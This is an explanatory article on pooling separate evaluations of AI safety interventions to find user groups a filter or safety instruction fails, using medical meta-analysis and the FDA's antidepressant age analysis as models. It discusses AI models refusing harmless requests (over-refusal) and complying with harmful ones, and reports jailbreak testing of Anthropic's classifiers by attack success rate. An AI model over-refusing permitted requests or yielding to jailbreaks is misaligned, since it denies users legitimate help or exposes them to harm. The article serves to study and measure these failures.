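# Combining separate evaluations of an AI safety intervention to find the user groups it fails

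## Background: what an evaluation of a safety intervention measures

A safety intervention is a change that a developer makes to an AI system to reduce harm. For a language model, a program that writes text in reply to a user's prompt, the change may be a filter that blocks dangerous answers, a standing instruction that precedes every question, or further training on how to respond to risky requests. Several developers and outside testers may evaluate the same intervention separately, each with their own prompts and scoring. An analyst can combine their results to try to learn which groups of users the intervention protects, fails or harms. The statistical methods come mostly from medicine, where researchers routinely combine trials of the same treatment, and they need some adjustment because AI systems are much easier to experiment on than patients.

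### Two arms and a judge

An evaluation begins with a set of prompts. The tester sends them to the system with the intervention and to the same system without it. These two conditions are called arms. A judge then scores every response as harmful or acceptable. The judge may be a person, another language model, or a simple rule that looks for certain phrases. Each arm's rate is the fraction of its responses scored as harmful, and the difference between the two rates is the estimated effect.

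Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), for example, tests filters that screen both what users send to a model and what the model sends back. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and tried them on its model Claude with and without the filters. Without the filters, 86% of the jailbreaks succeeded; with them, 4.4% did, a difference of 81.6 percentage points. An evaluation also needs harmless prompts, because a filter that blocked everything would stop every jailbreak. In Anthropic's test, refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points with the filters, a change small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the successor system refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real use.

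When the prompts are attacks, testers call the rate an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an estimate of the probability that an attack with a goal from a stated range would succeed, much as the survival rate in a drug trial is an estimate for patients outside the trial. This does not settle whether two such rates are comparable.

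### Average effects, conditional effects and interactions

Statisticians define effects through potential outcomes. Take one request from one user. Let Y(1) be the outcome with the intervention and Y(0) the outcome without it, each equal to 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it is not. The average effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E means the average over everyone in a stated population. A negative value means fewer harmful responses. The conditional effect restricts the average to users or prompts with given characteristics x:

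Δ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Medical statisticians call this the conditional average treatment effect (CATE). The interaction between groups a and b is Δ(a) − Δ(b). It is a sign reversal when one effect is negative and the other positive, meaning the intervention helps one group and harms the other.

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) reports effects that differ in this way. It tested an instruction to list the missing evidence in a medical question and to avoid a definite diagnosis when the evidence was insufficient. Unsafe overconfident answers fell by 31.6 points on questions stripped of clinical detail and by 6.7 points on complete cases (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 15.2). This is an interaction of about 25 points, but the missing detail may not fully explain it because the two kinds of question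 came from different collections. In a smaller test with contradictory evidence, the instruction seemed to help some models and make Gemini 3.5 Flash worse, which would be a sign reversal. However, a second judge's scores for the same answers showed a benefit for Gemini.

### Running the same prompt in both arms

A patient in a trial takes either the drug or the placebo, and nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared on the other. *Causal Inference* (2025) credits the statistician Paul Holland (1986) with naming this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Assigning patients at random makes the two groups alike on average, so the difference between their outcome rates estimates the drug's average effect, though its effect on any one patient remains unknown.

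A tester can run a language model afresh on the same prompt any number of times, so each prompt can be tested both with and without the intervention. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about survey respondents simulated by a model, whom the researchers could observe both with and without the treatment. A model picks its words partly by chance, so prompt i has some probability of a harmful response in each arm, p_i(1) with the intervention and p_i(0) without it. The effect on that prompt is p_i(1) − p_i(0). One run per arm gives a single draw from each probability, and more runs make the estimate more precise, as far as the tester's budget allows.

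Afrasyab used this paired design. Four models each answered 300 question variants with a standard instruction and with the safety instruction, which makes 1,200 pairs. Sorting the pairs by their two labels gives this table:

| | Safe with the safety instruction | Unsafe with the safety instruction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe without it | 556 | 52 | 608 |
| Unsafe without it | 348 | 244 | 592 |
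| Total | 904 | 296 | 1,200 |

Unsafe answers fell from 592 to 296, a drop of 24.7 percentage points. This difference is the 348 pairs that became safe minus the 52 that became unsafe, and the 800 pairs with the same label in both arms don't affect it. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses only the 400 pairs whose label changed. If the instruction had no effect, changes in the two directions should be about equally common, and a split of 348 to 52 is far more uneven than chance would produce.

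Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. Prompts that are risky in one arm tend to be risky in the other, and subtracting one score from the other cancels this shared variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formulas. Applied to the table above, they yield a standard error of about 1.5 points, compared with about 1.9 if the two arms had used separate sets of similar prompts. Both figures are probably too small, because they treat the 1,200 pairs as unrelated even though each question appears four times, once per model. Miller recommends correcting for this clustering, which tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test.

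Some of the 52 newly unsafe pairs may be cases in which the instruction did harm, but chance can also produce such pairs. Even if the instruction has no effect, a prompt with a 10% chance of an unsafe answer in both arms will go from safe to unsafe in 9% of paired runs (0.9 × 0.1) and from unsafe to safe in another 9%. To measure directly how many changes to expect from chance, evaluators can run the unchanged system twice and draw up the same table.

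*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) counts changes in both directions for a shortcut that speeds up certain models by running fewer of their internal components, though the shortcut is not a safety intervention. On one model and 472 harmful prompts, it turned 101 responses from safe to harmful and about 14 from harmful to safe. Two runs of the unmodified model with the prompts in a different order differed on 9 prompts in one direction and 11 in the other. The 14 apparent improvements therefore look like noise, but the 101 failures seem too many to explain that way.

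Noise remains even when the model always chooses its most likely next word. Under that setting, *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that only 12% to 58% of responses repeated exactly from run to run, because small differences in the order of the computer's arithmetic can change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses. The judge's verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, and the changes nearly cancelled out. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts five times on each of four small models. The label changed at least once for 5% to 12% of prompts at the same setting, and for 13% to 24% at a more random one, with some of the changes due to the judge. Changes that cancel out have little effect on an average over a thousand prompts, but they make a count of harmed prompts unreliable, and they may not cancel out in a user group with forty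 prompts.

Running each prompt several times in each arm and averaging the scores reduces run-to-run noise. In Miller's example, where prompts are spread evenly from certain failure to certain success, four runs per prompt halve the variance of the mean score, and no number of runs can remove more than two thirds of it. Wang (2025) compared a very large number of model pairs in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that, in paired comparisons, run-to-run noise usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. Repeating runs is therefore often worth the extra compute.

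### Beyond the prompts tested

The variance that repetition cannot remove comes from the choice of prompts. Another tester with an equally good set would have measured a somewhat different effect, and Wang points out that rerunning a fixed set cannot show how different. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, the US standards agency NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across a broader population of similar questions. Pairing measures the effect on the fixed set almost exactly, at least as the chosen judge scores it. Generalising to the broader population is as hard as it is in medicine, and often harder, because many test sets were not sampled from any population.

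Anthropic's evaluation contains both situations. Its harmless requests were a random sample of real conversations, so the 0.38 points apply to the actual users of one product at one time. Its jailbreaks were synthetic, so the 81.6 points apply to a mixture of attacks that Anthropic put together, and another mixture could give a different number. The same problem arises within every user group. A tester with fifty prompts in Yoruba can measure almost exactly what a filter does to those fifty and still not know whether they resemble what Yoruba speakers ask.

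Pairing also fails in some settings. In a long conversation, the user's second message depends on the first answer, so after one exchange the two arms no longer contain the same prompts. The tester can write the user's messages in advance, but this produces a conversation that nobody would have had. Alternatively, the tester can let the conversations diverge and use a large number of them to even out the differences. In a trial with real users, pairing fails because people cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts, as Wang notes. Someone who has read the unfiltered answer is no longer in the same state when they read the filtered one. The tester must then assign users to arms at random and can observe each user in only one arm, which is the fundamental problem of causal inference.

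### Three meanings of "user group"

A user group may be the people who write the prompts, such as speakers of a certain language or dialect, or people of a certain age. The groups then differ in the text of their prompts, so the tester needs prompts that people in each group wrote or plausibly would write.

The group an intervention fails may also be people in certain circumstances, such as illness or debt, which the prompt often leaves out. Two users can then send the same words and receive the same answer, but be harmed differently. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann (2025) asked evaluators to rate advice on health and money from three leading models. For highly vulnerable users, the same answers scored 5 out of 7 for safety when the evaluators didn't know the user's situation, and 3 out of 7 when they did. Evaluators who see only the exchange will miss such a group, however many prompts are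 tested.

In other evaluations, the group is the people a prompt is about, who may not have written it, as when a doctor asks about a female patient. The tester can switch the group by editing a single prompt, so prompts can be paired across groups as well as across arms. The tester also needs to check how often the answer changes after an edit that leaves the group the same. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence and kept the gender the same, the answer changed 14.1% of the time.

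An intervention that fails women asking about their own symptoms has a different fault from one that fails doctors asking about women. An analyst who groups both results under "gender" will average two unrelated effects.

### Combining several evaluations

Meta-analysis is the standard way to merge the estimates of several studies. Let evaluation k report an effect d_k with variance v_k, the square of its standard error. Inverse-variance weighting gives it the weight w_k = 1/v_k, so that precise evaluations count for more, and the pooled effect is

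d = Σ w_k d_k / Σ w_k, with standard error 1/√(Σ w_k).

This is the fixed-effect model, which assumes that all the evaluations estimate one true effect and that their results differ only by chance. The random-effects model lets the true effects vary around a common mean with variance τ². Statisticians call this variation heterogeneity. The weights then become 1/(v_k + τ²).

The choice of model can greatly change the pooled result. Suppose one evaluation finds a change of −25 points with a standard error of 1.5, and another finds −5 points with a standard error of 3. The fixed-effect model gives the more precise result four times the weight of the other, so the pooled effect is −21 points, with a 95% interval from −23.6 to −18.4 that contains neither result. The gap between the two results suggests a τ of about 14 points. The random-effects model therefore weights them almost equally, and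 the pooled effect becomes −15 points, with an interval from about −35 to +4. The wider interval is a better summary of the evidence, but it doesn't explain why the evaluations disagree.

*Comparison of Methods That Combine Multiple Randomized Trials* (Brantner, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) lists differences in sites, procedures and participants as the usual reasons that effects vary between medical trials. People with the same recorded characteristics may respond differently in different trials, so the paper defines a separate conditional effect, Δ_s(x), for each trial. Evaluations of AI systems differ in their prompts, judges and model versions. They may also differ in their mix of user groups, and an analyst looking for groups that the intervention fails wants to isolate the variation that comes from this mix.

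What an analyst can learn depends on whether the data are summary tables or individual records. A published table usually gives one rate per arm, perhaps broken down by a few groups that the testers chose. Record-level data have one row per prompt and response, with the arm, the judge's label and whatever the tester knows about the prompt and the user. Afrasyab's two totals, 592 and 296 unsafe answers, are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 296 newly unsafe pairs. Only the paired records show that there were 52. With records, an analyst can also form new groups, account for repeated questions and rescore every response with a single judge. Rescoring requires the text of the responses, which safety researchers have reason to withhold. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, for example, plan to publish the label of every response but share the responses only on request, because many contain harmful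 instructions.

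## Stating the effect to be estimated, and how an average hides harm

An average effect is a sum over groups, in which each group's effect counts in proportion to its share of the population:

average effect = Σ share(g) × Δ(g)

Take a filter that lowers the rate of harmful answers from 60% to 50% in group A and raises it from 2% to 6% in group B. The two effects are −10 points and +4 points. If p is group B's share of the prompts, the average effect is

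−10(1 − p) + 4p = −10 + 14p

When one prompt in ten comes from group B, the average effect is −8.6 points, and the filter looks like a success. The average effect is harmful only when group B supplies more than 10/14 (about 71%) of the prompts. Two careful testers could therefore report opposite results for the same filter because they tested different mixtures of the two groups.

A large harm to a small group may barely change the average. If 2% of prompts come from a group whose rate of harmful answers rises by 20 percentage points, that group adds only 0.4 points to the average. Afrasyab's test of a medical safety instruction used 1,200 pairs of answers and had a standard error of at least 1.5 points, so a test of that size could not detect a 0.4-point change in the average.

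### Pooling changes the shares again

Inverse-variance weights depend on how precise each evaluation is, not on how many users each group has. Suppose one tester evaluates the filter on group A only and another on group B only, each with 1,000 prompts per arm and different prompts in the two arms. The standard errors are about 2.2 points for group A and 0.9 for group B, because a rate near 5% varies less by chance than a rate near 50%. The fixed-effect model therefore gives group B 87% of the weight. The pooled effect is +2.1 points (95% interval 0.5 to 3.7), even though harmful answers fell by 3 points across all the prompts. A random-effects model weights the groups almost equally and gives about −3 points, which is correct for a population that happens to be split evenly between the groups.

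*Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis* (Dahabreh, Petito and colleagues, 2020) makes this criticism of meta-analysis in general and adds that most meta-analyses never name a target population. Its example is a pooled analysis of 11 trials of ACE inhibitors, a class of blood pressure drug, in people with kidney disease. Only 6% of the participants were African American, and seven of the trials enrolled no African American patients. The causes of kidney disease and the response to these drugs tend to differ in African American patients, so the pooled estimate is a poor guide to treating them.

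### Why the scale matters

A change in percentage points is one of several ways to express an effect. The risk ratio divides the rate with the intervention by the rate without it. The odds ratio does the same with odds, which are r/(1 − r) for an event with probability r. Analysts often report odds ratios because logistic regression, the usual statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them.

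The table shows an intervention that halves the odds of a harmful answer in two groups with very different starting rates.

| | Rate without | Rate with | Change in points | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk group | 60% | 42.9% | −17.1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Low-risk group | 10% | 5.3% | −4.7 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Both, half and half | 35% | 24.1% | −10.9 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

The two groups benefit equally on the odds scale. The high-risk group benefits more in percentage points, but the low-risk group benefits more on the risk ratio scale, with harmful answers falling by 47% against 29% in the high-risk group. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, warns that changing the scale can reverse the direction of an interaction in this way. Some interaction is also almost inevitable. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains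 that if the intervention has an effect and the groups start from different rates, the effect must differ between them on the difference scale, the ratio scale or both. An interaction on one scale may therefore reflect only the groups' different starting rates.

A sign reversal appears on every scale. If the intervention raises a group's rate, the difference is above zero and both ratios are above one, whatever the starting rate. If it leaves the rate unchanged, the difference is zero and both ratios are one. So the choice of scale affects which group seems to benefit most, but it can't change whether the intervention protects a group, fails it or harms it. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* draws a similar distinction in medicine between qualitative interactions, where a treatment helps one group and is useless or harmful in another, and quantitative ones, where it helps both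 but by different amounts. Its example of a quantitative interaction is tamoxifen, which helps against two types of early breast cancer but helps more against one.

For a decision about deployment, the difference in rates is usually the best scale, because it converts directly into numbers of people. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a blood pressure treatment that multiplied the risk of stroke by 0.6 in patients at both mild and moderate risk. To prevent one stroke, doctors had to treat 13 patients at moderate risk but 167 at mild risk. But a small difference may mean only that there was little harm to prevent, since a group with a 3% rate of harm cannot improve by 10 points. Testers can avoid most of these problems by publishing the rate in each arm for each group, so that readers can calculate any of these measures.

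### Odds ratios do not average

In the bottom row of the table, the change of −10.9 points is the mean of the two groups' changes, −17.1 and −4.7. The overall odds ratio, however, is not a weighted average of the groups' odds ratios, because it is 0.59 while the odds ratio in each group is 0.50.

Statisticians call a measure collapsible if the population's effect is always some weighted average of the groups' effects. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki, 2019) gives short proofs for the common measures. The difference in rates is collapsible with the groups' shares as weights, because a weighted sum of differences equals the difference between two weighted sums. The risk ratio needs weights proportional to each group's share times its rate without the intervention. In the table, these weights are 0.30 and 0.05,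 which give the correct ratio of 0.69. A plain average would give 0.62. No weights work for the odds ratio in general. The overall odds ratio can fall well outside the range of the groups' ratios, as in a population described by Colnet and colleagues where it is 0.166 for men, 0.167 for women and 0.26 overall.

Colnet and colleagues use 200 women and 2,000 men for this example, with each sex split equally between the two arms, so neither bias nor chance explains the gap. According to *Making apples from oranges*, the same thing happens in an ideal randomised trial of any size.

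This matters when an analyst collects odds ratios from several testers. With the data in the table, a tester who adjusts for group would report 0.50 and one who does not would report 0.59, and an analyst combining them in a meta-analysis would treat the gap as a disagreement. Pairing also changes the odds ratio. In Afrasyab's table of 1,200 pairs, 52 pairs became unsafe and 348 became safe, so the paired odds ratio is 52/348, or 0.15. The odds ratio from the two arms' totals is (296/904)/(592/608), or 0.34. Both calculations are correct, and the unsafe rate falls by 24.7 percentage points either way.

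Averaging odds ratios can even get the direction of the effect wrong. In groups A and B above, the odds ratios are 0.67 and 3.13. Meta-analysts average the logarithms of odds ratios, which with equal weights gives a combined odds ratio of 1.44, an apparent harm. Yet in a population split evenly between the groups, harmful answers fall from 31% to 28%, an odds ratio of 0.87. Huitfeldt and colleagues point out that averaging the rates within each arm before comparing the arms avoids this problem.

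### Harmful answers and refused harmless requests

An intervention can fail a group in two ways. The system may still answer the group's harmful requests (harmful compliance), or it may refuse the group's harmless ones (over-refusal). Testers measure these on different prompts, and one can improve while the other gets worse.

Suppose a filter lowers harmful compliance in one group from 30% to 12% and raises over-refusal from 3% to 15%. Merging the two into a single error rate creates another share-weighted average. If q is the proportion of requests that are harmful, the error rate changes by −18q + 12(1 − q), or 12 − 30q, percentage points. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the error rate falls by 3 percentage points. If only 1% of the group's real requests are harmful, it rises by 11.7 points. The merged rate also treats a refused homework question and a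 dangerous answer as equally bad, which few people would accept.

Separate estimates for each group also show when a filter has reduced harmful answers in one dialect only because it refuses nearly every request written in that dialect.

### The FDA's antidepressant analysis

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced the problem of a favourable average in 2006. Two years earlier, it had pooled 24 short trials of antidepressants in children and adolescents. *Overview for December 13 Meeting of Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee (PDAC)* (Laughren, 2006) reports that about 4% of patients on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo, and that none died by suicide. The FDA put a boxed warning on the drugs' labels, and its advisers asked for the same analysis in adults.

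*Risk of suicidality in clinical trials of antidepressants in adults* (Stone, Laughren and colleagues, 2009) describes how the agency asked eight drug companies for patient-level data from their placebo-controlled trials, most of them unpublished, and ended up with 372 trials and 99,231 adults. The companies searched their records for terms such as "overdos-" and "hang", and discarded false matches such as the "gas" in "epigastric pain". Raters who did not know which treatment a patient had received then sorted the events into a common set of categories. The main outcome was suicidality, meaning suicidal thoughts or anything more serious.

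People in trials for non-psychiatric conditions had very few such events. A combined estimate would have come almost entirely from psychiatric patients, and readers might have misapplied it to everyone else. The FDA therefore based its further analyses on the 77,207 participants in psychiatric trials:

| Age | Share of participants | Odds ratio for suicidality (95% interval) | Change in cases per 1,000 (95% interval) |
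|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 9.6% | 1.62 (0.97 to 2.71) | +5.3 (0.6 to 10.1) |
| 25 to 64 | 82.2% | 0.79 (0.64 to 0.98) | −1.5 (−2.8 to −0.1) |
| 65 and over | 8.2% | 0.37 (0.18 to 0.76) | −6.3 (−10.8 to −1.9) |
| All adults | 100% | 0.83 (0.69 to 1.00) | −1.3 (−2.6 to 0.0) |

The overall result suggests a slight benefit, but the drugs appear to have harmed the youngest adults. Among everyone aged 25 or over, the drugs reduced suicidality by 1.96 cases per 1,000. If under-25s make up a share p of participants, the share-weighted formula gives an average change of −1.96 + 7.30p cases per 1,000. At p = 0.096 this is −1.3, which matches the pooled figure. Had under-25s made up more than about 27% of participants, the drugs would have looked harmful overall, even with the same effects in each age group. Stone and colleagues note that the ages of participants in the companies' trials did not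 match those of people who take antidepressants, and that the overall estimates "are therefore not generalisable".

The evidence of harm in the youngest group is only moderately strong. The interval for its odds ratio just includes 1, while the interval for its difference in rates just excludes 0. The evidence that the effect depends on age is stronger. The odds ratio for under-25s was 2.05 times that for older adults (with an interval from 1.26 to 3.34), and the odds ratio fell by 2.6% with each year of age. The FDA had also planned to look at young adults, because they most resembled the adolescents in the earlier analysis, so it did not find them by searching through many groups.

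The FDA also analysed suicidal behaviour as a separate outcome. For under-25s the odds ratio was 2.30 (1.04 to 5.09), a larger increase than for suicidality as a whole. For ages 25 to 64 it was 1.03 (0.68 to 1.58), so the drugs seem to have reduced suicidal thoughts in this group without reducing suicidal acts.

None of this would have been visible in summary tables without an age breakdown. Laughren notes that an earlier British review of the companies' data could not separate patients by age because it had no patient-level records. Using odds ratios made little difference in the FDA's analysis, because suicidality affected only about 1% of participants and the odds ratio for a rare event is close to the risk ratio. Evaluations of AI systems often have rates between 10% and 90%, where the two ratios can differ greatly.

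In 2007 the FDA asked for antidepressant labels that distinguish the risk of suicidal thinking and behavior by age. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Antidepressant Use in Children, Adolescents, and Adults* lists an increased risk at ages 18 to 24, no increase above 24, and a reduced risk from 65. The warning gave absolute figures, including 5 additional cases per 1,000 patients aged 18 to 24, according to Psychiatric News' *Suicidality Warning to Be Extended to Young Adults*.

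Researchers still dispute the findings. *Methodological Flaws, Conflicts of Interest, and Scientific Fallacies* (Hengartner, 2017) relays the criticism that many cases were missing from the drug arms of the companies' data. If so, the true effects are worse than the table shows, and the benefit to older adults may be smaller than it appears or even absent. Missing cases would explain the trend with age only if the companies had missed more of them among older patients. *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* (Dawson and Pies, 2026) argues instead that the evidence points to protection in adults and no increase in completed suicide among the young. But completed suicide is a different outcome, and the FDA's adult trials contained only eight, too few to settle the matter. Regulators continue to warn patients, and in October 2026 Britain's medicines agency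 announced a new boxed warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour for antidepressant leaflets (MHRA, 2026).

### Writing the question down

An analyst can prevent many of these confusions by writing out the question before looking at any results:

> In [target population], how much does [intervention], compared with [comparison], change [outcome], expressed as [scale], within each of [groups]?

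Estimating an effect requires a comparison with what happens without the intervention, and this is easy to leave out. *Country-specific psychopharmacological risk of reporting suicidality comparing 38 antidepressants and lithium* (Eugene, 2024) found that reports of side effects from antidepressants mentioned suicidality more often for young adults than for older ones, and concluded that the FDA's warning remains valid. But the data contain no untreated patients, so the gap may come from a difference between young and older people that is unrelated to the drugs. Likewise, a high rate of harmful answers in one group with a filter switched on does not show that the filter harmed that group, because the rate may be just as high with the filter off.

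Here is the template filled in for the FDA's analysis and for an imaginary filter:

| Part of the question | Antidepressants | Content filter |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Assignment to an antidepressant | A stated version of the filter, applied to prompts and answers |
| Comparison | Assignment to placebo in the same trial | The same model and settings with the filter off |
| Outcome | Suicidality; suicidal behaviour separately | Harmful compliance; over-refusal separately, with a named judge for each |
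| Scale | Odds ratio and cases per 1,000 | Change in percentage points, with the rate in each arm |
| Groups | Under 25, 25 to 64, 65 and over | Language of the prompt: English, Spanish or Yoruba |
| Target population | None named; the participants were adults in company trials | All requests to one product in a stated month |

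## Choosing the groups: what evaluations have found so far

A tester filling in the template must list groups of users, and users can be grouped in very many ways, such as by language, dialect, age, illness, income or the subject of their question. The tester should choose the groups before seeing any results, and published evaluations offer some guidance on which to choose.

### Why to name the groups first

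Chance makes measured effects differ between groups even when the true effects are identical, so a tester who searches through enough groups will find one that the intervention seems to harm. The problem is worse when the tester forms the groups from the results. Suppose a tester measures an intervention in 16 languages and it has no true effect in any of them. By chance, about eight languages will show a small harm and the others a small benefit. If the tester labels these sets "harmed" and "protected" and compares them on the same data, their measured effects will not overlap, because the tester sorted the languages by those effects. If the effects follow a bell curve around zero, the averages of the two sets will differ by about 2.65 times the standard deviation within each set, well above the 0.8 that researchers usually call large.

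A group must also be defined by something the intervention cannot change. "Users who received a refusal" is a bad choice, because a filter changes who receives one. The refused users in the two arms would be different kinds of people with different requests, so comparing them would lose the benefit of pairing or random assignment.

The reason for naming a group therefore has to come from outside the data, as when the FDA singled out young adults because of its earlier findings in adolescents. An analyst with several evaluations can find a candidate group in one and test it in the others. Testers who know the groups in advance can also write enough prompts for each one.

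Most published evaluations compare safety levels between groups but do not measure an intervention's effect. Suppose that with a filter on, 4% of answers to English prompts and 12% of answers to Yoruba prompts are harmful. If the rates without the filter were 10% and 40%, the filter prevented more harmful answers in Yoruba than in English. If they were 10% and 12%, it did not reduce harmful answers in Yoruba, and if they were 10% and 8%, it increased them. A gap in safety levels is still a reason to choose a group for testing. Testers who can switch the intervention off can then measure its effect by rerunning the same prompts without it.

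### Language

There is good reason to suspect that language matters. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, cites a benchmark of 45,000 entries in 12 languages that found large differences in safety between languages. The paper also cites a review of nearly 300 publications in which English-only research still dominated. Fukui's own experiments go further by comparing the same simulation with and without a safety instruction.

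Fukui, a psychiatrist, simulated ten people living in a residential facility under an authority figure, following a script that grows steadily more coercive. Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B played all ten characters (agents) over 15 turns. The safety instruction told an agent to refuse to take part in harm and protect vulnerable people. Fukui gave it to none, two, five, eight or all ten agents, and ran each version 15 times in English and 15 times in Japanese.

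A keyword search then scored each of the 150 simulations on a harm index. The index adds the share of remarks with sexual content to the share containing private thoughts, which the agents write in parentheses or between asterisks, and subtracts the share with protective language. All three shares are first put on a common scale.

Between runs with no instructed agents and runs with ten, the average index fell from 1.27 to −1.22 in English and rose from −0.52 to 1.00 in Japanese. Fukui expresses these changes as Hedges' g, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation of the runs, with a small correction for sample size. Hedges' g is −1.84 for English and +0.77 for Japanese, so the effect reverses sign between the two languages.

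The evidence for the interaction is stronger than the evidence for the harm. The two effects differ by about 2.6 standard deviations, and their published intervals imply a rough 95% interval of 1.2 to 4.0 for that difference. The interval for Japanese alone, 0.06 to 1.92, barely excludes zero. This study was also exploratory, although the abstract describes all four of the paper's studies as preregistered. Fukui had started with four other hypotheses, none of which held up, and did not expect the reversal. But a later set of Japanese simulations with the same model showed a difference in the same direction, with the index averaging 0.22 when two agents had the instruction and −0.67 when none did.

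#### Sixteen languages

Fukui next tested 16 languages in two stages. The first compared groups with no instructed agents to groups with ten. The index rose in eight languages, most in Dutch (+1.87), Italian (+1.52) and French (+1.23). It fell in the other eight, most in English (−2.49), Russian (−1.83) and Turkish (−1.64). The plain average of the 16 changes is −0.10, so pooling the languages would have made the instruction appear to do almost nothing.

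Fukui then divided the languages by whether the index had risen or fallen, and reports that the two sets differed by 2.66 standard deviations. Splitting any bell curve centered on zero by sign produces almost exactly this gap, so it isn't evidence that there are two kinds of language. The instruction's effect probably does vary by language, though, because the 16 changes had a standard deviation of 1.2, and chance alone would produce about 0.6 if the runs varied as much as in the English and Japanese study. It is much less clear which languages the instruction harms.

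The second stage added groups with three, five and seven instructed agents. Fukui registered the two sets of languages before running it and found a clear interaction between them (p = 0.0003). Registering the sets first is better practice, but it may not have solved the problem. If the test used all 1,174 simulations, as the study's main analysis did, about 86% of the information about each language's slope came from the first-stage runs, because they lie at the two ends of the scale. Most of the evidence that the languages were sorted correctly would then have come from the same runs used to sort them. Fukui could have avoided this by estimating the effects from new runs only.

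In the eight languages where the index had first risen, the combined effect was +0.20 and not statistically significant. Grouping the languages by that first rise would have pushed even this figure upwards. The data therefore fit better with an instruction that fails to protect users in these languages than with one that harms them in all eight, although the increases in Dutch, Italian and French are large enough to justify a separate test.

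Registering a test in advance also does little good if the test is easy to pass. Fukui predicted that a second index, meant to capture agents who speak protectively while withdrawing into private thought, would rise more in countries that readily accept unequal power. The correlation was 0.47 (p = 0.064), and Fukui counted the prediction as supported because the registered threshold was 0.3. With 16 languages, a correlation above 0.3 would occur by chance about one time in eight.

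#### What the harm index measures

The split between the two sets of languages came from the private-thoughts component, on which they differed by 2.2 standard deviations (p = 0.003). They did not differ significantly in sexual content (p = 0.83) or protective language (p = 0.14). A simulation can therefore score as more harmful because its agents write more private thoughts, which is a questionable measure of harm. Fukui argues that withdrawal into private thought is a warning sign in group therapy, but the experiments don't show that it means the same in a language model.

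Other measures from the first study show no reversal. With all ten agents instructed, protective language rose to 1.6 times its former level in Japanese and 2.4 times in English. When the authority figure ordered silence, refusals rose from 52% to 74% in Japanese and from 62% to 75% in English. Fukui objects that the Japanese agents mostly appealed to group harmony and seldom defended anyone in particular. That may be a weakness, but a tester who used refusals as the outcome would have reported that the instruction helped in both languages.

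#### Other models

Fukui repeated the English and Japanese comparison on two more models, with ten runs per condition:

| Model | Change in harm index in English (95% interval) | Change in harm index in Japanese (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.84 (−3.24 to −1.06) | +0.77 (0.06 to 1.92) |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.21 (−2.38 to −0.45) | −0.50 (−1.27 to 0.37) |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | −0.62 (−1.64 to 0.21) | −0.14 (−1.10 to 0.68) |

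English speakers seem to gain more than Japanese speakers in all three models, although in the second and third the difference could easily be due to chance. Only Llama shows harm in Japanese. The two newer tests are hard to interpret because the instruction did not raise protective language by the planned 20% in either model, in either language. It may have had little influence on these models.

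The safety instruction was always in English, even when the agents spoke Japanese. Fukui acknowledges that the model may follow a foreign-language instruction less well, which would be a simpler explanation than anything about Japanese culture. The measured effect is relevant either way to a developer who uses one English instruction worldwide, but if the simpler explanation is right, translating the instruction might be enough to fix the problem. Claude translated the materials for the 16-language study, and no native speaker reviewed them. These results come from a single author, and another team should repeat the experiment with translated instructions and a more direct measure of harm.

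### Past behaviour

The largest search for differences between users comes from Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials there, each with 100,000 users. The filters hid offensive posts and comments written by people rather than by an AI system, but a developer could run the same kind of trial on a chatbot's users.

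The first trial, in 2022, hid comments only after a member had reported them, when many people had already read them. Views of offensive comments fell by 12%. The second, in 2023 and 2024, used a classifier to score text as soon as someone posted it, and cut views of offensive posts by 95% and of offensive comments by about 70%. Neither filter detectably changed how often people visited, how much they read or posted, or how much offensive content they wrote.

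Grüning and Katsaros also checked whether opposite effects on different users had cancelled each other out. They grouped users by how often they had visited in the 30 days before the trial, whether they had posted anything, and whether they had seen offensive content. These are sound choices, because the filter could not have affected what people did before it existed.

In the first trial, the researchers tested the interactions directly and found none that was statistically significant on any of 12 outcomes. One of these null results is surprising because frequent visitors presumably see more offensive comments, so a filter that removed the same percentage for everyone would spare them a larger number. Either the filter removed a smaller percentage for them or the test missed the difference.

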